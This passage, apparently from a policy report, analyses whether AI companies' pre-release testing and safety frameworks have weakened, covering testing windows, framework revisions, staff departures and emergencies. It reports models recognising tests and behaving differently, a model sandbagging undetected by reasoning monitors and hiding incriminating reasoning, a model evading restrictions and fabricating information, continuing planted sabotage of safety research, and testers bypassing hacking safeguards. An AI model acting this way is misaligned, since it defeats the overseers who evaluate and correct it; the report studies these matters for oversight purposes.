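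| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio (biology only) | 8 days | 6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | UK AI Security Institute, METR | At least two days on hacking safeguards, unfinished at release | Not stated |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | METR, but not the UK institute | Not known | Not known |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Outside testers of its safeguards | Not known | Not known |
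| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | METR, UK AI Security Institute | Not known | Not known |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most serious risks and most testing methods. AEF-1, another 2025 standard, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

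GPT-5 is the only model whose testing period may have reached the benchmark of 20 working days. METR got access on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before OpenAI released the model, but it delivered preliminary results on 1 August and may not have had access after that. Most of the other testing periods were between a quarter and a half of the benchmark. The UK institute had Opus 4.6 for three days, or 15 per cent of the benchmark, although the US government's testing centre had about a week with the same model.

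These figures show that external testers nearly always have less time than European regulators and industry experts consider normal. They do not show that companies broke the code, because several of the tests took place before it existed, and a company's own staff may test for much longer than its outside partners.

### Trends by company and tester

METR's time with OpenAI's models did not shrink steadily, as it would have if companies were cutting tests a little at every release. METR had one to two weeks in September 2024, one week in February 2025, two to three weeks that April, three weeks in August and two in November. No dated METR test of a later OpenAI model is available.

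The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models looks more like a decline. It had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. In June 2026 it tested the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable 5 for hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the institute got round them for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. The institute described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

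In September Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. The UK institute did not test the model before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to selected American organisations, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the institute had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. Anthropic has not publicly explained the difference.

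A pause in testing may be part of the explanation. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its AI agents acted against real people during one of them, and it resumed most testing only around the beginning of October. But the pause did not cover its misalignment tests, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

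By November the institute was testing again. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next system card, discusses the institute's results alongside METR's. The institute's access had fallen over two releases, dropped to nothing for one, and then returned. The missed release resembles an emergency suspension because testing stopped completely for one identifiable model, although Anthropic did not cite an emergency. Outsiders cannot tell whether access returned to eight days or to three, so they do not know whether the earlier decline had become the new standard.

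Apollo Research responded differently to short notice. It received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, for a release on 5 February. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. It refused to count a hurried look as a test, which is the opposite of normalization. This refusal kept Apollo's approval meaningful but did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

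Chen found only one figure for Google, a vague "number of weeks" of outside testing for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, which isn't enough to show a trend.

### Press reports about OpenAI's own testing

Testing appears to have lasted much longer in 2023. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to examine GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, though it did not say how long each expert had access. In 2024, outside red-teamers could use versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch.

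The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its own tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. This account is compatible with the two and a half months of red-teaming, because one group can test a model for months while another rushes the tests that matter most for the release decision.

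In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for tests that had previously taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. At least one outside group had longer than days, since METR had two to three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released that month. But if the tester was right about GPT-4, the European benchmark of four weeks would have been too short for that model.

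Complaints continued in July 2026, when some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

On this evidence, testing time fell sharply somewhere between 2023 and late 2024 and has since fluctuated at a low level. This differs from the smooth decline in the earlier example, where a company cuts a fifth from every test. Testing may have declined gradually inside the companies during that period, but there are too few public figures to show it.

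### What the dates leave out

Many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. Companies might be more willing to disclose long testing periods than short ones, in which case the typical period is shorter than the table suggests. Chen also warns that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing. Testers may need to set up their tools, share a capped connection, or report early enough for the company to read the results.

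Outside testers may also test a different version from the one the public gets. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested early versions of Mythos 5. Some products reach users without a full test of their own. OpenAI wrote in GPT-5's system card that it had not rerun its safety tests on GPT-5 Pro, a setting that uses more computing power for each answer, because it considered the standard version's results a strong proxy. That may well be true, but confirming it would require running the tests on GPT-5 Pro.

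More frequent releases make the figures even harder to interpret. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. To give testers 20 business days with Opus 5.5, Anthropic would have had to hand it over a week before releasing Fable 5.1, so a small outside team would have been testing both models at once.

A short test is easier to defend if each model differs only a little from the last. Suppose, as before, that a serious fault takes two weeks to find on average. A one-week test then misses it 61 per cent of the time. If the fault persists through three releases, three one-week tests together miss it 22 per cent of the time, the same as one three-week test. But the company may have released two faulty models before the testers find it, and the testers have only one week to find a fault that first appears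 in the third model.

### Why shorter tests may be better tests

AI companies can do far more testing in a week than they could in 2023, because AI models now run many of the tests. AI investigators conducted about 2,900 investigations of Mythos 5's behaviour, most of them containing several conversations. Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack a slightly different model with very similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours, and found no general way past the safeguards. The UK institute could not have matched that volume in a few days, although its specialists found weaknesses that the outsiders did not.

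The best evidence that testing has improved is OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a trial on about 1.3 million conversations with versions of GPT-5, in which staff forecast how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, the forecast would typically have been about 7 or 15. Once the system is running, OpenAI can test more behaviour by buying more computing time, so a shorter testing period need not mean fewer tests.

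The method can't reliably measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it examines only one reply at a time. It also relies on people's conversations with an older model, which don't include the ways people will use any abilities that only the new model has. OpenAI says red-teaming and searches for rare catastrophes are still necessary.

Outside testers benefit much less. They cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so OpenAI tried the same method with a public collection called WildChat, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat results are still informative, but the larger error means automation has mainly sped up the tests companies run on themselves. External testers still have to fit slow, specialised work into a week or so, and their work is the main check on whether a company has judged its own model fairly.

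System cards have also grown, but their length is poor evidence that testing keeps expanding. Fable 5's card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another review. About 200 of those pages cover risks, and the rest deal mostly with the model's abilities and possible welfare. The card for Fable 5.1, published less than three months later, has about 125 pages on risks. Its misalignment assessment shrank from about 120 pages to 50 and has no section on tests by the UK institute. Anthropic may have written more concisely because the model resembled the previous one.

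### Models that recognise tests

A longer or larger test helps little if the model behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested. This problem has grown quickly. In June 2026 the UK institute showed Mythos 5 pairs of records, one from real use and one imitation, and asked which was real. The model was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Earlier Claude models had scored between 60 and 78 per cent.

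The institute had also made its tests more realistic. In runs where it let the model act freely, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the added realism barely reduced the model's ability to identify a test when someone asked, so it may have recognized the tests without saying so.

Anthropic's own measurements cover more recent models, all scored in the same way. According to cheema, awareness of a test influenced a choice in 32 per cent of audit records for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The share of records free of this influence therefore fell from 68 to 57 per cent over a few months, without anyone shortening a test. This is the closest the public record comes to showing a steady decline from one release to the next.

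Replaying real conversations makes tests much harder for a model to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, so it apparently could not tell them apart. It recognised traditional tests almost every time. To test work with tools, OpenAI has another model imitate the files and programs that an AI agent would use. At first a judge could nearly always pick out the imitation, but after OpenAI gave the imitating model more information, the judge did no better than chance.

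The simulation could give false reassurance because it partly relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Astra may misbehave half as often, or some of the drop in warnings may come from misbehaviour that leaves fewer traces, and the number of warnings alone isn't enough to tell which. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects limits better, and it says it needs methods that do not depend on written reasoning.

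### Use inside the company before testing ends

The dates in the table count back from public release, although staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively in its own work before release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), during pre-release testing the 5.2 models helped its engineers move software to new systems in projects that would otherwise have been infeasible.

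In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, says that models inside the companies have not necessarily been through much safety testing, and that the published tests may not have represented how companies actually used the models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a clever misaligned model would already do harm in training or internal tests. If he is right, even testing 20 business days before release could come too late.

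Internal use is also one of the best tests available, because the work is real and the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. While Anthropic's staff were trying Mythos 5, automated monitors detected it getting round restrictions to finish tasks and making up information that could have affected security. Ordinary tests might have missed this. But to get that evidence, the company gives the model access to its own systems before it understands how the model behaves.

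OpenAI has responded by moving some tests earlier. It introduced an alignment test that a model such as Astra must pass before staff can use it. It had already simulated internal use of GPT-5.5 by replaying 120,000 coding sessions that employees had run with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of that simulation, and OpenAI still released it. The rates of misbehavior may have been acceptably low, but earlier and better testing protects people only if a bad result can change the decision.

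### Less time, less breadth or less reliability

The claim that each release is tested a little less is weakest for testing time. External testers get far less time than the European benchmark, and probably much less than they did in 2023, but METR's time with OpenAI's models rose for most of 2025. The UK institute's shrinking access to Anthropic's models fits the claim better, but the evidence for it consists of three clear measurements, the first of which rose before it fell.

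The range of tests has mostly grown. In 2023 nobody replayed a million conversations or searched a model's internal workings for signs that it had recognized a test. The share of testing done by outside groups has not grown as reliably. METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment, and it tested Mythos 5 on a deliberately minimal set of tasks to get a quick answer. Independent groups that try to make up for this after release face other obstacles. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards blocked some of their questions or passed them to a weaker model.

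The claim holds best for the reliability of tests, although tests usually became less reliable because models became more capable, not because the tests became smaller. Anthropic used to show that its models were not dangerously good at AI research by giving them tasks they would fail. Mythos 5 passed the top human threshold on all but one, so Anthropic said that the tasks no longer provided evidence and stopped using them for this purpose. Instead, it relied largely on its employees' experience that the model could not replace them. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's ability with its 38 hardest software tasks either, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. Harder tests are expensive. One firm told Axios that a good hacking test would require unpublished software flaws costing $50,000 to $100,000 each.

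NASA also had inconclusive tests, and it relied instead on the argument that new damage was within past experience. The card for Fable 5 contains a trace of that reasoning. The UK institute had written the opening of several tasks so that the model appeared to have begun sabotaging safety research, then tested whether it would continue. Mythos 5 did so 14 per cent of the time, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic did not consider this dangerous, partly because the institute had written the initial sabotage, which is a reasonable point. It also said that earlier models had produced similar results in tests of this kind, but the institute's figures showed a large increase.

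One such sentence is slight evidence for normalization, but some of Anthropic's other actions are evidence against it. After the summer's incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It also published most of the results that make its tests look unreliable, whereas NASA's temperature data never reached headquarters.

Mowshowitz agrees with most of Anthropic's decisions about the 5.2 models but objects that nobody has said what score on the biological tests would count as too high. Each model scores a little better than the last, and each time the company judges it to be still below the threshold. He doubts that this method would identify the first model to cross it. The problem lies in how the company interprets the results, so longer tests would not solve it.

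## How AI companies have changed their safety rules

A company can also get a model past a release gate by rewriting the rule. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised theirs too. Many of the changes loosened the rules. The companies may have been getting used to more risk, or they may have learned that some of their early rules did little good.

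### A test for telling learning from normalization

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies show the same four mechanisms that preceded the *Challenger* accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. These are production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from past success and the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI companies likewise define, run and enforce their own tests.

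Barkett and colleagues accept that this isn't proof. Looser policies and the departures of safety staff are consistent with deviance becoming normal, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They therefore propose comparing many policy revisions with the events around them. If deviance were becoming normal, revisions would follow competitive events, make the wording more permissive and entrench clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals. If organisations were learning, revisions would follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen the danger thresholds.

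The date of a policy revision is weak evidence that a company was reacting to its rivals, because rivals release models so often. What the revision changed, and why, is better evidence. Suppose a company's rivals together release one major model a month on average, at random times. On any given day, there is then a 63 per cent chance that one has come out in the past month. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. Even if it ignored its rivals completely, there would be about a 39 per cent chance that six or more of those revisions came within a month after a rival's release.

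### The main revisions

Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog.

| Company and date | Before | After | Direction | Stated reason | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Full tests at least every three months | At least every six months | Looser | Teams had to rush quarterly tests | The latest tests had finished three days late |
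| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Stricter safeguards once a model can copy itself and survive unaided | More tests at that point | Looser | The ability seemed less dangerous than expected | A year's experience with the policy |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Tests for dangerous persuasion | No longer a tracked danger | Looser | It did not meet new criteria for tracking | OpenAI was about to release o3 |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | No clause on rivals | May adjust safeguards after a rival's dangerous release | Looser | Other developers might release such models | As above |
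| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect models from theft by all but the most sophisticated state-backed insiders | No need to stop any sophisticated insider | Looser | Insiders add little to the dangers in question | Anthropic was about to release the first model that needed this protection |
| Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | Threshold added | Stricter | New research on manipulation | OpenAI had dropped persuasion in April |
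| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Looser | One company cannot make the industry safe alone | Anthropic was finding a major threshold hard to rule out |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Separate reports on abilities and safeguards | Regular reports on overall risk, some with outside review | Stricter | An earlier report had proved useful | As above |

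Anthropic's policy changes of October 2024 look most like learning, but they also resemble the way NASA moved its standards to fit what had already happened. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported four lapses. It had finished a round of tests late, replaced some specified tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests to give the required safety margin. It started tracking the missing techniques, and for the other three lapses it changed or clarified the rule.

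Anthropic had a good argument for longer intervals between tests, because quarterly deadlines made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. A three-day delay alone would hardly justify doubling the interval. The change was an improvement if the later tests caught more problems, but the changelog has no evidence on that.

The change of May 2025 doesn't fit Barkett's test at all. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is plausible, but no new discovery or rival's release seems to have prompted the change. People often examine a requirement closely only when they are about to have to meet it, which is also when they have the most reason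 to find it excessive. A fair test would compare revisions with a company's own deadlines as well as outside events.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that commitment with a promise to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must match their protections. In all other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

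Anthropic (2026) explained that tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It also thought one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

This explanation contains both kinds of evidence that Barkett and colleagues want to separate. The ambiguity of the tests was new safety information. But two weeks earlier Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold, which was, if anything, a reason to keep the promise. The justification for weakening it was a belief about competition, that a pause by one company would do little good. That belief may be correct, in which case Barkett and colleagues' test would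 count a sensible decision as normalization.

The promise had also been weakening for some time. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that Anthropic had once committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. That commitment was gone by March 2025, and the changelog does not list its removal. A pause costs more for a company that has not prepared for it, which makes it easier to argue against.

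The exceptions for competition grew as well. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. By October 2024, a footnote allowed lower safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, putting the world at serious risk. In 2026, Anthropic turned this emergency provision into a general condition by making rivals' behaviour part of the main rule, although it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

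Other facts count against normalization. Anthropic announced the rewrite publicly and explained what it was giving up. It rejected the option of keeping the promise but defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, because this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

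### How rivals entered the other companies' rules

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Under the April 2025 version, as quoted by METR, OpenAI does not release a model with a High level of ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development too. The change replaced a fixed limit with a judgement about what is sufficient, though the old scores also involved judgement.

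OpenAI added the clause on rivals' releases at the same time. Its conditions are stricter than short descriptions of it suggest. Before lowering its own safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical abilities, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. If two companies followed such a clause, they could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. However, the least careful developer's safeguards would still determine how far both could lower theirs.

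The condition about overall risk is the weak point, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may add little danger, and a third even less. A company that reasons this way compares each release with the current state of the industry instead of its original standard, much as NASA compared new O-ring damage with past damage. The clause also has no end date and doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

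Google DeepMind had added a similar caution in February 2025, writing that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. By February 2026, all three companies had made some of their protections depend on what competitors do. Barkett and colleagues predict that companies will add such clauses if deviance is becoming normal, and these clauses are the strongest evidence for their view.

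But the companies have sometimes moved in different directions. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Five months later DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies had access to much the same published research, so new information alone can't explain both decisions. OpenAI also tightened its internal rules in 2026, after safety incidents led it to pause some training.

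### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) graded how strongly the April 2025 framework pushes OpenAI's leaders towards each action, based on whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands that action. They also compared the risks the framework covers with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT.

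Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requests, but does not require, tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It gives low priority to 21 of the 24 risk categories. The chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, decides how much money the work gets, and can act without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse the chief executive's decisions, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would, partly because its attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 failed.

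Their main conclusion depends partly on how they define a demand. They count something as a demand only if nobody can get around it, and point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file. No company policy could meet that standard, and neither could most laws. They also wrote that Altman co-led the board's safety committee, but he had left it in September 2024. Still, they are right about the chief executive's powers. If the chief executive can lawfully overrule advisers, the company can release a model they think is unsafe without waiving or revising its rules.

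### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic treats AI that greatly speeds up AI research as a separate danger because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Its July 2026 policy sets a threshold for this danger that can be met in two ways. The first is that models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic sees AI abilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

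Anthropic narrowed the definition on 8 July. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it, Anthropic would not count this doubling as meeting the threshold, because overall progress would be no faster than before. The company argued that the other causes of slowing might continue to cancel out the help from AI. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach just as Anthropic was approaching it.

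In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with too few participants and poorly designed questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before AI could do all of the work.

Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version of its August report. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it concealed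 how close the estimate was to the threshold of two, which readers most needed to know.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

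Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

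Anthropic was cautious in declaring the threshold met before its current models clearly met it, and it is hard to imagine NASA's booster managers doing the same. But the declaration committed Anthropic to much less than it would have in 2023. Anthropic must get an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on models that meet the threshold. It must delay development only in the competitive situations described above, and a company with close rivals will rarely be able to show that it has a clear lead.

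Outsiders also can't check the judgement properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the testers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This differs from structural secrecy, in which nobody hides anything, because Anthropic withheld the evidence deliberately. Its reason may be good for safety, and it let METR disclose the removal.

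### What safety staff said

People who have worked on safety at these companies could know whether standards slipped between the published versions. Barkett and colleagues suggest collecting their accounts and name three people who left OpenAI in 2024.

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable AI, wrote that over the past years safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. William Saunders told a Senate committee that OpenAI had pioneered some kinds of testing but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. Leike and Saunders both described a pattern over time, and neither pointed to a decision to stop testing.

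Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that he had expected OpenAI to invest much more in safety as its models became more capable, but that it never did. If he is right, protection could weaken without any cuts to safety work, because the same effort protects less as the models become more dangerous.

Kokotajlo also told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board with OpenAI had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that it had run the trial without prior review and that the board had approved it later. This was a single decision to skip an approval step, but there was no emergency, and the later approval made the omission look like a matter of timing.

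In 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports's *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers rejected that account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

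That dispute matters mainly because staff who fear dismissal may tell external testers less. It concerns one decision, which wasn't about waiving a test, and the public evidence doesn't settle whose account is right.

The statements support slow decline more than sudden suspension, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo worked at the same company and left within a few months of one another, so they were partly describing the same events and had probably discussed them. People who leave in protest are also not typical of the staff. But OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged criticism until May 2024, so some critics may have stayed silent. The companies' replies are mostly too general to contradict the statements. To answer a claim that testing has become less rigorous, a company would have to publish what its tests caught each year.

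### Whether a company can deviate from its own rules

One objection to this argument is that deviance requires a settled standard. NASA had one for its O-rings, since the designers allowed no burning. AI companies wrote their first frameworks as guesses about models that did not yet exist and said they would revise the frameworks, so on this view replacing a bad guess is not deviance.

The objection holds for some revisions. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then decided that the levels of ability it had chosen were not dangerous enough to need them. If that judgement was correct, the old rule was too strict, and loosening it did not remove a needed protection.

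However, NASA and its contractor also wrote their own O-ring standard, and could have revised it openly if they had understood the joint well enough. The standard was useful because it recorded what people believed was necessary before any launch depended on meeting it. A company's first framework may be wrong, but it is useful for the same reason, because the company wrote it before knowing which models it would hold back.

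Barkett and colleagues use the objection to support their claim, arguing that where no mature standard exists, whatever companies do becomes the standard, so practices that would look deviant in an older industry look normal from the start. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because there may be no earlier, safer practice to compare with.

Collman and colleagues note that oil companies formally record known risks, along with either a plan to reduce each one or a manager's signature accepting it, and that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of disaster. None of the five AI frameworks they reviewed stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. Without such a figure, nobody can easily tell whether a revision allows more risk.

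Outside rules are also starting to push companies to set risk thresholds in advance. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one, because dangerous abilities did not come in neat groups. Four months later, the European code of practice called for its signatories to define at least one tier of risk that their model had not yet reached. This serves much the same purpose as the dropped commitment, since a company that always has a higher threshold written down cannot wait for a model's results before deciding what would be too dangerous.

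California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They may rewrite the framework, but they must publish a justification for any material change. Over several years, those justifications should give researchers a better record for Barkett's test than companies' voluntary changelogs.

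## What happened to testing in actual AI emergencies

Since the end of 2022, at least ten events have alarmed AI companies and governments enough to change their plans. Some began with a rival's product, and one was a war. In the others, a model had got out of control or had become unusually good at hacking. The public record doesn't clearly show that anyone skipped a required test before putting a model into use in any of the ten. Rivals' products led to faster reviews or earlier launches, while safety concerns mostly delayed releases and led to more testing. Too little is public about the war to tell how it affected testing.

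| Case | Did anyone declare an emergency? | Was a test skipped or shortened? | Who decided | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Yes, a "code red" over ChatGPT | Google planned faster reviews | Google's leadership | Not known |
| OpenAI, Dec 2025 | Yes, a "code red" over Gemini 3 | No test named in reports | OpenAI's leadership | Alarm due to end in January 2026 |
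| Iran war, from Feb 2026 | A war | Not known | US Department of War | Not known |
| Claude Mythos, Apr 2026 | No | No, Anthropic held the model back | Anthropic | Restricted access became usual for Mythos models |
| Claude Fable, mid-2026 | Not known | None reported; export controls caused a delay | US government | Anthropic later released newer Fable models |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | No, but officials had security concerns | None reported; OpenAI was to stagger the release | US government | Not known |
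| OpenAI's long-running model, mid-2026 | No | No, OpenAI added tests | OpenAI | Limited use resumed |
| Hugging Face breach, July–Aug 2026 | Yes, an "unprecedented cyber incident" | OpenAI halted some tests along with training | OpenAI | Work resumed in stages under stricter rules |
| OpenAI, Sept–Oct 2026 | Yes, a pause for its most capable models | OpenAI halted tests along with training | OpenAI | Work resumed under stricter rules |
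| GPT-6.1 Astra, Sept 2026 | No | No, OpenAI delayed the release | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November |

### Two "code reds"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, soon declared a "code red". Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, according to slides described in a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald. In interviews reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), six current and former employees of Google and Meta described pressure to move faster. Meta staff had circulated memos asking the company to approve AI products more quickly. Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing possible harms, and wrote in its slides that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

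Google's "green lane," a new and faster review procedure, is the best evidence that a commercial alarm weakened checks on AI. But the evidence only shows what Google planned, and no published account lists the checks that reviewers then dropped. The reviews were also mainly about fairness and ethics, since companies did not yet have safety frameworks for dangerous abilities. The green lane was a procedure with no end date, rather than a waiver, so even if Google adopted it in a panic, it could have become the ordinary way to approve a product.

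A former Google employee made a more serious allegation in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. The employee said that reviewers had judged the chatbot Bard unsafe and advised against launching it, but that a manager edited their answers before the company's leaders saw them. If that is true, the leaders did not knowingly override the reviewers' warning. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence.

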